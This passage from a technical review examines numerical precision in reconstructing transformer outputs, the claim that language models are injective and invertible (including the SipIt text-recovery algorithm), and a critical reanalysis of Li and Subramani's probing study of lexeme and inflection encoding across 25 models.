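| float16 | 9.8 × 10^-3 | 9.8 × 10^-3 |
| float32 | 1.2 × 10^-6 | 1.2 × 10^-6 |
| float64 | 2.2 × 10^-15 | 1.0 × 10^-8 |

In *Differences between implementations*, a thread on PyTorch's forum, a user computed one linear layer in two equivalent ways and summed the absolute differences between the outputs. The sum was 0.0275 in float32 and 5.7 × 10^-11 in float64. The ratio of these sums, 4.9 × 10^8, is close to the ratio of the two formats' machine epsilons, 5.4 × 10^8, so rounding explains the discrepancy. The float32 sum worried the user, but it looked large only because it covered many entries.

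Golden's figures follow the same pattern less closely:

| Format | Reported error | Error divided by machine epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| float16 | about 10^-3 | about 1 |
| float32 | about 10^-6 | about 8 |
| float64 | about 10^-14 | about 45 |

If the error were strictly proportional to machine epsilon, the last column would be constant. It varies by a factor of 45, which is small next to the error's fall of eleven orders of magnitude. The reported errors are only orders of magnitude, the first two use a different measure from the third, and higher-precision sums inside GPUs probably reduce the float16 error. A better-controlled test would run one model on one prompt in every format with the same measure, though I wouldn't expect it to change the conclusion. The float64 result alone limits any missing term to about 10^-14 of the output, unless that term cancels against rounding error.

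The ordinary Jacobian is a useful negative control because its error doesn't come from rounding. In the Swish example from the previous section, it is off by 24% in any format with enough digits to show it. On Golden's prompt it failed even in float64, so the test can distinguish a wrong reconstruction from a right one. But it is a coarse control, because so much is wrong at once. Leaving the divisor unfrozen in just one layer would better show whether the test detects small mistakes.

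An error can stop falling even when the algebra is right. If one operation in a float64 program converts its input to float32, the error will level off somewhere near 10^-7. The precision test shows only that something other than float64 rounding is contributing to the error, so the programmer still has to find the cause.

### What the numerical test adds to the algebra

The algebra guarantees that the detached Jacobian is exact for every text. A numerical test covers only the texts it was run on, and it cannot distinguish zero error from an error smaller than the rounding noise.

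The test checks whether the code implements the algebra correctly. A forgotten bias or a misplaced detach command would make the program wrong even if the algebra is right. Even one prompt is quite informative, because the difference between the model's output and a faulty reconstruction is typically a smooth function of the weights, and unless such a function is zero everywhere, it is zero only for exceptional weights. In exact arithmetic, a single test with randomly chosen weights would therefore almost certainly expose the fault, but with rounding it exposes only faults larger than the rounding noise.

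### Recovering the input text

Another exactness claim rests on the same property of smooth functions. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different texts almost never give the same final vector at the last token. A function is injective if it always sends different inputs to different outputs. The theorem covers transformers with a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length, in which each token's vector depends only on that token and earlier ones.

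The proof takes two texts, s and s', and considers the squared distance between their last-token vectors as a function of the model's weights θ:

d(θ) = |r(s; θ) − r(s'; θ)|²

1. All the usual components, such as softmax, GELU and normalisation with a positive constant, are real-analytic, which means that a power series describes them around every point. So d is real-analytic too.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, like a curve on a sheet of paper. A randomly chosen point has probability zero of landing on the curve.
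3. For any two texts, some weights make d positive. If the texts differ at the last token, the weights can pass that token's embedding through unchanged. If they first differ earlier, an attention head can copy information from that position to the last one.
4. Random initial weights therefore avoid d = 0 with probability one. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it can't squash a region with positive volume onto a set of measure zero. After any finite number of steps, the probability of a collision is still zero.

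There are finitely many texts up to the maximum length, so the result holds for all pairs of texts at once. It has exceptions, such as a model in which two vocabulary items have identical embeddings. More importantly, the theorem guarantees only that the distance between two texts' vectors is greater than zero, so a distance of 10^-300 would satisfy it. It also shows only that the vector contains information about the text, not that a linear probe can read it.

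Nikolaou and colleagues therefore measured distances in trained models. They took 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and other sources, and compared the last-token vectors of all 5 billion pairs. They counted a distance below 10^-6 as a collision and found none. These were the smallest distances in four of the models:

| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
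| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |

Residual vectors usually get longer with depth, so the growing distances don't necessarily mean that the texts become easier to tell apart. Dividing each distance by the length of the vectors would show whether they do. The fixed threshold also doesn't account for vector length. Rounding a vector of length 1 to bfloat16 can move it by up to 0.004, which is four times the smallest distance in Llama's first layer.

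Random pairs of texts also tend to be very different, so collisions between them are already unlikely. A harder test appended every vocabulary item to each of the ten texts with the closest vectors, compared the results, and found no collisions in GPT-2 small or Gemma3-1B. The paper reports more than 343 billion pairs for each model, but that number fits only Gemma, whose vocabulary allows 34 billion pairs per text. GPT-2's 50,257 tokens allow 1.3 billion pairs per text, or about 13 billion for all ten.

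### What rounding does to the guarantee

The theorem is about real numbers. The paper acknowledges that quantisation, storing numbers in a coarser format, can create collisions, but treats this as a deliberate exception. Every floating-point format is also coarser than the real numbers, though, and collisions must exist for long texts because there are more possible texts than vectors the format can represent.

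In a running model with a long context, the map from texts to last-token vectors isn't literally injective, because there are more possible texts than vectors. A GPT-2 small vector has 768 entries, which take up 12,288 bits in float16, so there are at most 2^12,288 different vectors. GPT-2 accepts texts of 1,024 tokens, and its vocabulary allows about 2^15,992 of them, so some must share a last-token vector whatever the weights are. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries per vector and accepts about 128,000 tokens. Even in float64, some texts longer than about 15,500 tokens must collide. Nearly all of the colliding texts would be gibberish, and nobody may ever find a pair, so the count doesn't conflict with the experiments.

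The recovery algorithm, SipIt, avoids this problem because it uses the vectors at every position in one layer. The first vector depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries vocabulary items until one gives a matching vector. It keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position, where it only has to tell apart the possible next tokens after a known beginning. The search needs at most one pass through the vocabulary per position, and it uses derivatives to try likely candidates first. Efficient recovery from the last vector alone is still an open problem.

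On 100 texts of 20 tokens each, SipIt recovered every token from GPT-2 small in an average of 28 seconds per text. Trying candidates in random order also recovered everything, but took 3,890 seconds. An older method that searches for prompts with gradients recovered nothing.

SipIt also has a guarantee for noisy vectors. Let Δ be the smallest distance between the vectors of any two candidate tokens at a given position. If noise moves the observed vector by less than Δ/2, the observed vector is still closer to the correct candidate's vector than to any other, and recovery succeeds. This guarantee is more useful than injectivity on a real computer because it specifies how much precision is enough. But applying it requires knowing Δ, and the theorem gives no lower bound for Δ.

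Nikolaou and colleagues also tested models with weights quantised to 4 or 8 bits. These are the smallest last-layer distances:

| Model | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.281 | 6.597 | 1.274 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.748 | 2.692 | 1.136 |
| Phi-4-mini | 18.368 | 20.956 | 8.780 |

They conclude that quantisation more than doubles the smallest distance. It does for the 8-bit models and for Phi, but 4-bit weights increase it by only 79% for Llama and 54% for Mistral. The float32 figure for Llama is also about twice the 0.620 in the previous table, so the two experiments may have differed in some other way. Larger distances could again reflect longer vectors.

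SipIt recovered all 50 ten-token texts from the 4-bit versions of both Mistral and Llama, trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. The paper presents this as robustness to quantisation noise. But if the same quantised model produced both the observed vectors and the candidates, there was little noise to overcome. A harder test would match vectors from the quantised model against candidates from the original. Rounding the weights is also different from rounding the vectors, and only the latter makes collisions unavoidable.

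### The same text in a different batch

GPUs usually process several texts together in a batch. The batch can change how the software divides up and orders the sums used to compute a text's vector, and so how it rounds them, even though the other texts have no mathematical effect on that vector.

*Exact Sparse Assignment with Costly Target Embeddings* (Hasani Balyani, Movahhedrad and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) measured this effect in float16 by encoding the same texts in batches of 1, 8, 32 and 64 and comparing the vectors with a stored set. Across two small text encoders and four datasets, the largest change in a single entry was between 0.0003 and 0.0012. Whole vectors, which had length 1, moved by up to 0.0022. Vectors inside a large language model might move more or less.

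They discovered the problem because it looked like a bug. Their algorithm finds the best one-to-one matching between records in two databases, and they checked its answer against vectors computed separately in other batches. The answer fell short of the best score by 2.5 × 10^-6, 25 times the allowed error, and they stopped the experiment. When they instead checked each answer against the vectors the algorithm had used, all 120 timed runs were optimal to within 7 × 10^-13. Of those answers, 45 would have failed the original check.

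A reconstruction test can go wrong in the same way. Golden's float16 error of about 10^-3 is the same size as these batch effects, so anyone repeating the test should compare the reconstruction with the output of the same run. This isn't always possible for SipIt, because someone who obtained float16 vectors from a busy server wouldn't know which other texts had been in the batch. Their candidate vectors could then differ from the observed ones by far more than 10^-6 even for the correct token, and recovery would be guaranteed only where the difference stayed below Δ/2.

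## Word identity and inflection in 25 language models

A linear probe needs much less numerical precision than an exact reconstruction, because it only has to give the right class the highest score. Li and Subramani used such probes to answer their question about "walk", "walked", "jump" and "jumped", in a study published at the computational linguistics conference ACL in July 2026. They tested 25 models, from BERT Base with 110 million parameters to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, in six languages. They conclude that linear probes can decode a word's inflection at every depth, but that its lexeme becomes harder to decode in deeper layers. Their accuracies mostly support this, but their control tasks provide much weaker evidence about lexemes than Li and Subramani suggest.

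### How the study worked

The texts come from Universal Dependencies, a collection of sentences in which linguists have labelled every word's dictionary form and grammatical features. The English part has 54,816 nouns, verbs and adjectives. They cover 7,848 lexemes and 11,720 word forms, but only eight inflection labels: singular and plural for nouns; base, past and third person for verbs; and positive, comparative and superlative for adjectives.

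For each word, Li and Subramani followed these steps:

1. They ran the sentence through the frozen model and saved the word's residual vector at every layer. If the tokeniser had split the word, they used the vector of its last fragment.
2. They put 70% of the words in a training set, 10% in a validation set and 20% in a test set, with the same mix of inflections in each.
3. At every layer, they fitted one ridge probe for the lexeme and another for the inflection, with λ = 0.01.
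4. They did the same with an MLP probe that had 64 hidden units.
5. They repeated the fits on control tasks with random labels.

The researchers tested 19 models on English. For Chinese, French, German, Russian and Turkish, they used four versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Google's multilingual mT5, and one Goldfish model per language. The Goldfish models are small, share one architecture, and were each trained on 200 million tokens of a single language.

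### Lexemes become harder to read with depth

Li and Subramani report that linear lexeme accuracy in English started at 0.8 to 1.0 and fell towards the last layer. DeBERTa, an encoder model from Microsoft, had the steepest fall, from 0.9 to 0.3. The MLP probes showed a similar decline. These are their lexeme accuracies at five relative depths, where relative depth is a layer's number divided by the number of layers:

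| Model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 0.906 | 0.888 | 0.808 | 0.719 | 0.629 |
| DeBERTa V3 Large | 0.920 | 0.885 | 0.781 | 0.574 | 0.318 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.906 | 0.884 | 0.844 | 0.734 | 0.571 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.976 | 0.891 | 0.823 | 0.683 | 0.655 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.913 | 0.935 | 0.831 | 0.818 | 0.506 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.863 | 0.808 | 0.857 | 0.840 | 0.568 |

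In the older models, accuracy falls gradually. In Llama, it is almost as high at 75% of the depth as at the start, then falls in the last quarter. In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy rises from 0.732 at half depth to 0.812 before dropping to 0.506. Instruction tuning changes little, although the tuned model has slightly higher final-layer accuracy than its base model in all six pairs. The largest difference is in Qwen2.5 1.5B, where the tuned model scores 0.812 and the base model 0.731.

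For Turkish, Li and Subramani write that linear lexeme accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.25, the most dramatic decline of any language. This does not match their tables. The linear probe on the Turkish Goldfish model fell from 0.978 to 0.614, and the linear probes on the other five models ended between 0.731 and 0.796. The closest match to 0.25 is the MLP probe on Qwen2.5 1.5B, which ended at 0.232, so they may have described the wrong probe.

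The tables also show that lexeme accuracy doesn't always start high. These are linear accuracies:

| Language | Goldfish 0% | Goldfish 25% | Goldfish 100% | Qwen2.5 7B 0% | Qwen2.5 7B 25% | Qwen2.5 7B 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.972 | 0.941 | 0.751 | 0.883 | 0.983 | 0.776 |
| French | 0.888 | 0.813 | 0.619 | 0.541 | 0.943 | 0.714 |
| German | 0.886 | 0.831 | 0.569 | 0.480 | 0.942 | 0.651 |
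| Russian | 0.896 | 0.854 | 0.631 | 0.315 | 0.960 | 0.696 |
| Turkish | 0.978 | 0.973 | 0.614 | 0.531 | 0.974 | 0.777 |

In Qwen, lexeme accuracy for Russian triples in the first quarter of the network, probably because the probe reads only the last fragment of a split word. Qwen's vocabulary covers many languages, so it probably splits Russian words more often than a tokeniser built for Russian does. The last fragment is then often an ending that hundreds of words share, and its embedding contains nothing about the earlier fragments. Attention takes a few layers to bring that information over. For split words, lexeme information at the probed position therefore builds up before it fades, and the claim that it is most accessible in layers 0 to 2 doesn't hold.

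Li and Subramani examined tokenisation in a separate test, using analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to what?". They did arithmetic on embeddings and checked how highly the right answer ranked. Single embeddings for whole words worked much better than averages over fragments. This confirms that splitting a word matters at the input, but not how splitting affects the curves for later layers.

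### Inflection stays readable

Linear probes predicted English inflection with an accuracy between about 0.9 and 1.0 at nearly every layer. MLP probe accuracy stayed between 0.919 and 0.986 for the six models in the first table. The clearest exception was Qwen2.5 1.5B, where MLP probe accuracy rose from 0.666 to 0.956 by a quarter of the depth. Accuracy was lower in Turkish than in the other languages, with linear probes scoring 0.827 to 0.903 at the last layer.

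A sensible baseline for the English inflection probes is 72.7% accuracy. Each inflection label belongs to only one part of speech, so a probe that could only tell nouns, verbs and adjectives apart could label every noun "singular", every verb "base" and every adjective "positive". By the paper's counts, that would be right for 39,832 of the 54,816 words. The probes clearly beat this baseline, so they do read inflection, but part of speech accounts for a large share of their score. In Chinese, it accounts for practically all of the score, because words rarely change form and only three of the roughly 6,300 test words had a label other than singular, base or positive.

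Overall accuracy also hides the rare categories. These are linear accuracies for English, averaged over layers:

| Inflection | Test words | BERT Base | GPT-2 Small | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | 3,587 | 0.971 | 0.964 | 0.977 | 0.965 |
| Base | 1,833 | 0.965 | 0.958 | 0.972 | 0.954 |
| Positive | 1,785 | 0.946 | 0.941 | 0.957 | 0.921 |
| Plural | 1,247 | 0.983 | 0.974 | 0.989 | 0.972 |
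| Past | 1,003 | 0.967 | 0.956 | 0.964 | 0.945 |
| Third person | 249 | 0.960 | 0.828 | 0.886 | 0.774 |
| Comparative | 76 | 0.817 | 0.840 | 0.904 | 0.647 |
| Superlative | 52 | 0.759 | 0.754 | 0.907 | 0.630 |

The error rate is 3 to 6% for the past tense but as high as 37% for superlatives. Comparatives and superlatives make up 1.3% of the test words, so getting every one of them wrong would barely change the overall error rate. At least some of these errors come from the probe rather than the model. Ridge regression on one-hot labels tends to give rare classes low scores. Replacing it with an MLP probe raised superlative accuracy from 0.754 to 0.870 in GPT-2 Small and from 0.542 to 0.817 in the German Goldfish model.

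Third-person verbs were easy to identify in BERT and hard to identify in GPT-2. One possible reason is that a word like "walks" can be a verb or a plural noun, and BERT uses the words on both sides of it, while GPT-2 uses only the earlier ones. This can't be the whole explanation, since OLMo-2 7B also uses only earlier words and reached 0.938.

These results may partly reflect spelling rather than grammar. Most English past-tense forms end in "-ed", so a vector that encodes the ending would be enough to classify them. Hewitt and Liang found a similar problem in their part-of-speech experiments, where an MLP probe often labelled names such as "Operations" in "Cara Operations Co." as plural because of the final "s". Their linear probe made this mistake less often. Forms with more than one function, such as "put", which can be present or past, would help distinguish grammar from spelling, but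 Li and Subramani list such forms among the things they did not examine.

### Why lexeme probes have low selectivity

Li and Subramani report a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection in most of the six languages, and near zero for lexemes in all six. They infer from the lexeme result that lexical retrieval "relies entirely on memorization". The claims about inflection and lexemes both need qualification.

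The word form almost entirely determines the lexeme label, just as it determines the control label, so a probe that recognises "walked" can do well on both tasks regardless of what the model encodes about lexemes. *Probing via Prompting* identified this weakness of control tasks. The Chinese data has 11,237 word forms and 11,184 lexemes, so nearly every form has its own lexeme. The real and control tasks therefore differ almost only in their class names, and the difference in accuracy must be about zero.

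A linear probe's capacity to memorise also grows with the number of classes. In Pythia 6.9B, where a residual vector has 4,096 entries, a probe for eight inflections has 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 weights. A probe for 7,848 lexemes has about 32 million, or about a thousand times as many.

Giving each word its own label makes the labels easier for an affine classifier to learn, as the four-word model shows. A straight line can cut off any single corner of a square, so the classifier can always learn four separate labels. With only two labels, it fails on the two assignments that give opposite corners the same label. Likewise, in a space with many dimensions, the classifier can easily separate one word from all others but struggles to split thousands of words into eight arbitrary groups.

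So the lexeme control task is much easier for a linear probe than the inflection control task, and the two selectivities aren't comparable. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the control accuracies themselves. For the linear probes on the Russian Goldfish model, they are:

| Relative depth | Lexeme | Lexeme control | Inflection | Inflection control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.896 | 0.872 | 0.932 | 0.427 |
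| 25% | 0.854 | 0.739 | 0.952 | 0.384 |
| 50% | 0.758 | 0.601 | 0.975 | 0.312 |
| 75% | 0.710 | 0.535 | 0.968 | 0.293 |
| 100% | 0.631 | 0.461 | 0.950 | 0.262 |

At depth 0, both control tasks require the probe to recognise the same word forms in the same vectors, but it gets 87% of the labels right on one task and 43% on the other.

Inflection selectivity isn't high at every layer either. In Pythia, it was 0.017 at depth 0, 0.347 at a quarter of the depth and 0.484 at the end. Inflection accuracy hardly changed between those layers. Selectivity rose because the control task became harder, as one would expect if word forms become harder to recognise. The high values show that words with the same inflection have something in common in the residual stream. Li and Subramani take them as a sign that models learn general rules of morphology rather than arbitrary mappings, but a model that had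 stored "past" with each verb it knew would produce them too. To test for a rule, one could train the probe on some verbs and test it on others, preferably including invented ones.

### What is left of the claim about lexemes

Low selectivity changes what the probes measure, but it doesn't refute the claim that lexemes become less readable with depth. A lexeme probe that relies on word forms measures how well a linear map can recognise them. The falling accuracy on the control tasks is further evidence that this gets harder in later layers.

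Is there any evidence for lexemes as such, something that "walk" and "walked" share? There is some, and it comes from the selectivity that Li and Subramani describe as near zero. In English, linear lexeme selectivity at half depth was 0.117 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, 0.134 in Pythia and 0.152 in OLMo-2. A probe can beat its control score by using what it learned from one form on another form of the same lexeme. Random labels don't allow this, since "walk" and "walked" get unrelated ones. If that is the source of the selectivity, it should be higher in languages with more forms per lexeme. These are the figures for Qwen2.5 7B at half depth:

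| Language | Word forms per lexeme | Lexeme selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.00 | −0.001 |
| German | 1.32 | 0.104 |
| English | 1.49 | 0.121 |
| French | 1.77 | 0.145 |
| Russian | 2.86 | 0.218 |
| Turkish | 3.09 | 0.003 |

Five of the six languages fit the pattern perfectly. Turkish doesn't fit it at all, and it is hard to say why because its dataset is the smallest of the six (20,881 words). In the Russian Goldfish model, lexeme accuracy also fell less than its control (0.265 compared with 0.411), so information shared by all forms of a word seems to last longer than information that identifies each form.

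This is still modest evidence, because "walk" and "walked" also share letters and often a token. A vector that encoded only the first fragment of a word would help the probe in the same way. A cleaner experiment would train the probe on some forms of each lexeme and test it on a form left out of training, as with "jumped" in the four-word example. Testing pairs such as "go" and "went" would rule out spelling as the explanation.

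Li and Subramani caution that their lexeme task has thousands of classes, many with few examples. In English, the average lexeme has about five training examples, while the average inflection has about 4,800. The results for nouns, verbs and adjectives show the effect of frequency. In every English model, the linear probe scored higher on verb lexemes than on noun lexemes, for instance 0.926 against 0.856 in Pythia. The test data contain 2.7 times as many noun lexemes as verb lexemes, but the corpus has only 1.6 times as many nouns as verbs, so the average verb lexeme appears more often.

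These caveats can explain why lexeme accuracy is lower than inflection accuracy, but they can't by themselves explain why it falls with depth, because the classes and their frequencies are the same at every layer. They can exaggerate the fall, though. If later layers blur all features equally, accuracy will drop much sooner with 7,848 closely packed classes than with eight. The inflection control task partly addresses this problem, since it has as many classes as the real inflection task, and its accuracy falls while accuracy on the real task stays flat. But its labels still require the probe to tell thousands of word forms apart. Probes that each choose among eight common lexemes, with as many examples as for the inflections, would make a fairer comparison.

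### Does the lexeme become nonlinear?

To find out whether a feature is present in a form that a linear probe misses, Li and Subramani define the linear separability gap:

gap = accuracy of the nonlinear probe − accuracy of the linear probe

A gap near zero suggests that a linear map is enough, while a large positive gap suggests that the feature has a nonlinear form. For inflection, the gap was small everywhere, at 0.01 to 0.05 in mT5 and the Goldfish models for most languages, and around zero or slightly negative in Qwen. This is good evidence that inflection is linearly decodable, because the MLP is the more powerful probe for this task. In Pythia, it has about 263,000 weights, eight times as many as the linear probe.

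For lexemes, the MLP is instead the smaller probe, because everything passes through 64 hidden units. In Pythia it has about 764,000 weights, 42 times fewer than the linear probe. An MLP this narrow can do worse than a linear probe even if the vector has plenty of nonlinear structure. In Pythia, the MLP's average accuracy on nouns was 0.774, compared with 0.856 for the linear probe. In BERT Base, whose vectors are much shorter, the MLP did better, with 0.775 compared with 0.636. Hewitt and Liang recommended narrow hidden layers because they make memorising harder, but ten units were enough for their 45 part-of-speech tags, and the advice doesn't carry over to thousands of lexemes.

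The description of the gap in other languages is also unreliable. Li and Subramani write that it was negative in every language, from −0.2 to −0.5, but in the French Goldfish model at half depth it was +0.202. In the Turkish Goldfish model at the same depth it was −0.509, even though they say elsewhere that Turkish benefited most from the MLP. In the final layers of Qwen2.5 7B, the gap was strongly negative in French, German and Russian. It would have been positive if lexemes became more nonlinear there and the MLP could read them.

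In one version of the abstract, Li and Subramani claim that lexical information becomes increasingly nonlinear in later layers. In the version published at ACL, they write only that lexical identity "increasingly weakens with depth", which is all these probes can support.

They also tried random forests, which average many decision trees, on inflection. Accuracy was only 0.65 to 0.90 and declined in deeper layers. Being nonlinear didn't help, probably because each tree tests one entry of the vector at a time. In the four-word model, neither entry alone gives the tense, but their difference does. Trees have difficulty with a feature that lies along a direction involving hundreds of entries, which a linear probe can read easily.

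### Attention outputs and the residual stream

Li and Subramani also trained probes on the output of the attention heads, averaged over all heads in a layer. Lexeme accuracy there fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 in the middle layers and then partly recovered, while in the residual stream it stayed between 0.6 and 0.9. Inflection accuracy was between 0.7 and 1.0 in both, but higher in the residual stream. They conclude that attention mainly handles relations in context rather than knowledge about words.

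The result makes sense because the residual stream already includes the word's embedding, so attention doesn't have to write the word's identity at that position again. Attention instead brings in information from other positions, including grammatical clues. However, averaging over heads also makes this result more likely. Heads can write different things along the same coordinates, and these partly cancel in the average. If the average runs over the heads' separate outputs, it is also a far shorter vector than the residual vector. Both effects would hurt a probe with thousands of classes more than a probe with eight. Probing the attention block's actual contribution to the stream would avoid the problem.

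### One direction with nearly all the variance

Another measurement concerns how many dimensions the vectors occupy at each layer. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variance, and so on. Li and Subramani counted how many of these directions, or components, cover 50% of the variance:

| Model | Entries per vector | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
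|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 768 | 123 | 100 | 88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 373 | 240 | 35 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 4,096 | 404 | 310 | 41 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 113 | 1 | 118 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 391 | 1 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1,536 | 184 | 1 | 9 |

In the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, Pythia and Qwen, a single component covers over 90% of the variance. The paper's text also includes OLMo-2 in this group, but the table does not. The MLP probe still reads inflection from Qwen's middle layer with 95.6% accuracy, which is surprising if the vectors are nearly one-dimensional.

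The vectors probably still vary in many directions, even if one direction accounts for nearly all the variance. A few enormous values are enough to produce that result. Suppose each of the 1,536 entries in Qwen's vectors normally has a standard deviation of 2, but one vector in a hundred has an entry of 8,000. The ordinary variation contributes 1,536 × 4 = 6,144 to the total variance. The outlier adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 8,000², or about 634,000, which is 99% of the total. The other 99 vectors vary as much as they did without the outlier, and a probe can use all of that variation.

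Language models have such outliers, called massive activations, typically at the first token of a text. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that one singular value must dominate when the first token's vector is much longer than the others, and finds this effect at a fixed layer in each model, such as layer 5 in Pythia 410M. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), the first token's vector grows abruptly at one layer and becomes nearly the same for every input.

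This may also explain why the models fall into two groups. The standard tokenisers for BERT, DeBERTa, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 place a special token before the text, and that token can take on the massive activation. Those for GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 don't, so the first word of the sentence is the first token, and its vector enters the probe's data whenever it is a noun, verb or adjective. If this explanation is right, the compression reflects sentence openings more than how the models represent words. An easy check would be to leave the first word of every sentence out of the probe's data.

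In Li and Subramani's probe results for Pythia and Qwen, lexeme accuracy is lower at the last layer than in the middle layers. This contradicts their statement that lexemes are least separable in the middle layers, which they link to the compression there.

### Early and late in training

Li and Subramani repeated the probes on OLMo-2 and Pythia checkpoints saved during pretraining. Lexeme accuracy peaked early in training and then slowly declined. Inflection accuracy was high and stable at every checkpoint and depth. They suggest that the pattern comes from the transformer architecture rather than from training.

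The lexeme result suggests the opposite. If accuracy declines as training goes on, training is at least part of the reason word identity fades. The stable inflection accuracy is compatible with their view, but confirming it would require testing an untrained model. Even with random weights, "walked" has a different embedding from every other token, so a probe could memorise its inflection. The probe's selectivity on an untrained model would therefore be more useful than its accuracy. Training also produces the dominant component. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* finds that in Pythia 410M and 6.9B, the compression and the long first-token vectors appear together early in training and then persist.

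### Steering the probe instead of the model

All of this concerns what a probe can decode. To test whether the inflection directions also have a function, Li and Subramani built a steering vector for each inflection i:

s_i = μ_i − λ × (average of μ_j over the other inflections j)

Here μ_i is the mean vector of all words with inflection i, and λ is a strength setting unrelated to the ridge penalty. They added s_i to the vectors of 1,000 test words and recorded how much the MLP probe's probabilities changed and how often its prediction flipped. Most models scored above 0.95 on both measures at every layer.

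These scores are high almost by construction, because moving a vector from one group's mean towards the other's will usually change the prediction of an MLP probe trained to separate past from present. They don't measure any effect on the model's output, since none of the model's later layers run on the changed vector. In the four-word model, adding (2, −2) to "walk" turns (0, 2) into (2, 0), which is the vector for "walked", and the tense probe flips. But if the later layers use only x1 + x2, the output stays the same, because the sum is 2 both before and after the change. Li and Subramani acknowledge that they measured changes in the probe's predictions rather than in the model's output.

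Large values of λ make the test weaker still. Write each mean as μ_i = m + d_i, where m is the average of the eight means and the d_i add up to zero. Then

s_i = (1 − λ) m + (1 + λ/7) d_i

The tested values of λ ranged from 1 to 100. At λ = 1, the first term vanishes and the vector contains only what is specific to the inflection. At λ = 100, it contains −99 m and about 15 d_i. This pushes every word far outside the range of vectors the probe was trained on, so a change in the probe's prediction there means little.

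The Qwen models were an exception. Their scores dipped to between 0.6 and 0.7 at about 10% of the depth and then recovered. The cause of the dip remains unclear. Li and Subramani attribute it to the dominant component in Qwen's middle layers, but they report no dip for GPT-2 and Pythia, which also have such a component. They also argue elsewhere that low dimensionality makes steering more effective.

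*Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) reports the kind of experiment missing here. The researchers added tense and aspect directions to the residual streams of two models as they generated text, then judged the output. The interventions worked better for tense than for aspect, and better on arbitrary sentences than on tasks where earlier examples set a pattern to follow.

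## Where the current token can be recovered and where it fades

Li and Subramani concluded that a word's lexeme becomes harder to read in deeper layers. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, June 2026) reports a different curve for the current token. Linear probes identify it best in the first layers and worst around the middle. Their accuracy then partly recovers before dropping again near the output.

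### A probe that answers with an embedding

Llama 3.2 3B has about 128,000 vocabulary items and 3,072 entries per vector, so an ordinary linear probe would need 393 million weights, and many items would never appear in its training data. Rizwan and colleagues instead train one affine map per layer, which turns the residual vector h into another vector of the same length:

z = W h + b

They compare z with e_v, the model's own input embedding for vocabulary item v:

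score(v) = (z · e_v) / (|z| |e_v|)

The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and the probe predicts the item with the highest score. All items share the same W and b, which have only 9.4 million entries in total, so the probe can identify tokens that never appeared in its training data.

Cosines lie between −1 and 1, a range too narrow for a softmax over a large vocabulary. If the correct token scored 1 and the 128,000 others scored 0, the correct one would get a probability of only 0.00002. The probe therefore multiplies all scores by a learned factor. A factor of 20 would raise that probability to 0.9997.

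The training text comes from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Rizwan and colleagues cut it into sequences of 50 tokens and typically used 3,000 of them, or 150,000 tokens, for each of the training, validation and test sets. W starts as the identity matrix, and training minimises

loss = cross-entropy + 10^-6 × (sum of the squared entries of W − I)

Cross-entropy is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the probe gives the correct token. The second term discourages large remappings, but only very weakly. For a random rotation in 3,072 dimensions, the sum is about 6,144, which adds only 0.006 to the loss. If a layer had only rotated the token information away from the input embeddings, the probe could undo the rotation with almost no penalty. The penalty is therefore unlikely to explain low accuracy in the middle layers, though a probe that starts at the identity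 might need more training there.

### The valley

Rizwan and colleagues studied base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. They also studied two embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3-12B, which are trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Cross-entropy peaked over roughly the middle half of the network. They place the centre of this region at 40 to 60% of the depth, or about layers 19 to 29 of the 48 in Gemma 3 12B.

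An affine map recovers tokens less well from the layers in the valley, but a nonlinear search such as SipIt could still recover them.

The accuracy of word-sense probes dips at similar depths. Rizwan and colleagues trained linear probes on Gemma 3 12B to choose among the 1,000 most frequent senses in SemCor, a corpus with a sense label for each word. Accuracy fell at intermediate depths and partly recovered later. This may just reflect the token valley, since most of the 1,000 senses belong to other words and identifying the word therefore helps a great deal. In contrast, Lad and colleagues' probes for whether "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences did best in the middle layers. Identifying the word doesn't help with that task, because both sentences contain it.

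### Same words or same meaning?

Rizwan and colleagues also tested whether shared words make sentences look more alike than shared meaning does. Each test has three sentences, for example:

- Anchor (a): "A motorcycle is parked inside of a building."
- Paraphrase (p): "The building contains the parked motorcycle."
- Distractor (d): "A motorcycle is parked outside of a building."

They represented each sentence by the average of its token vectors or by its last token's vector, scaled to length one. The model passes if

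distance(a, p) < min(distance(a, d), distance(p, d))

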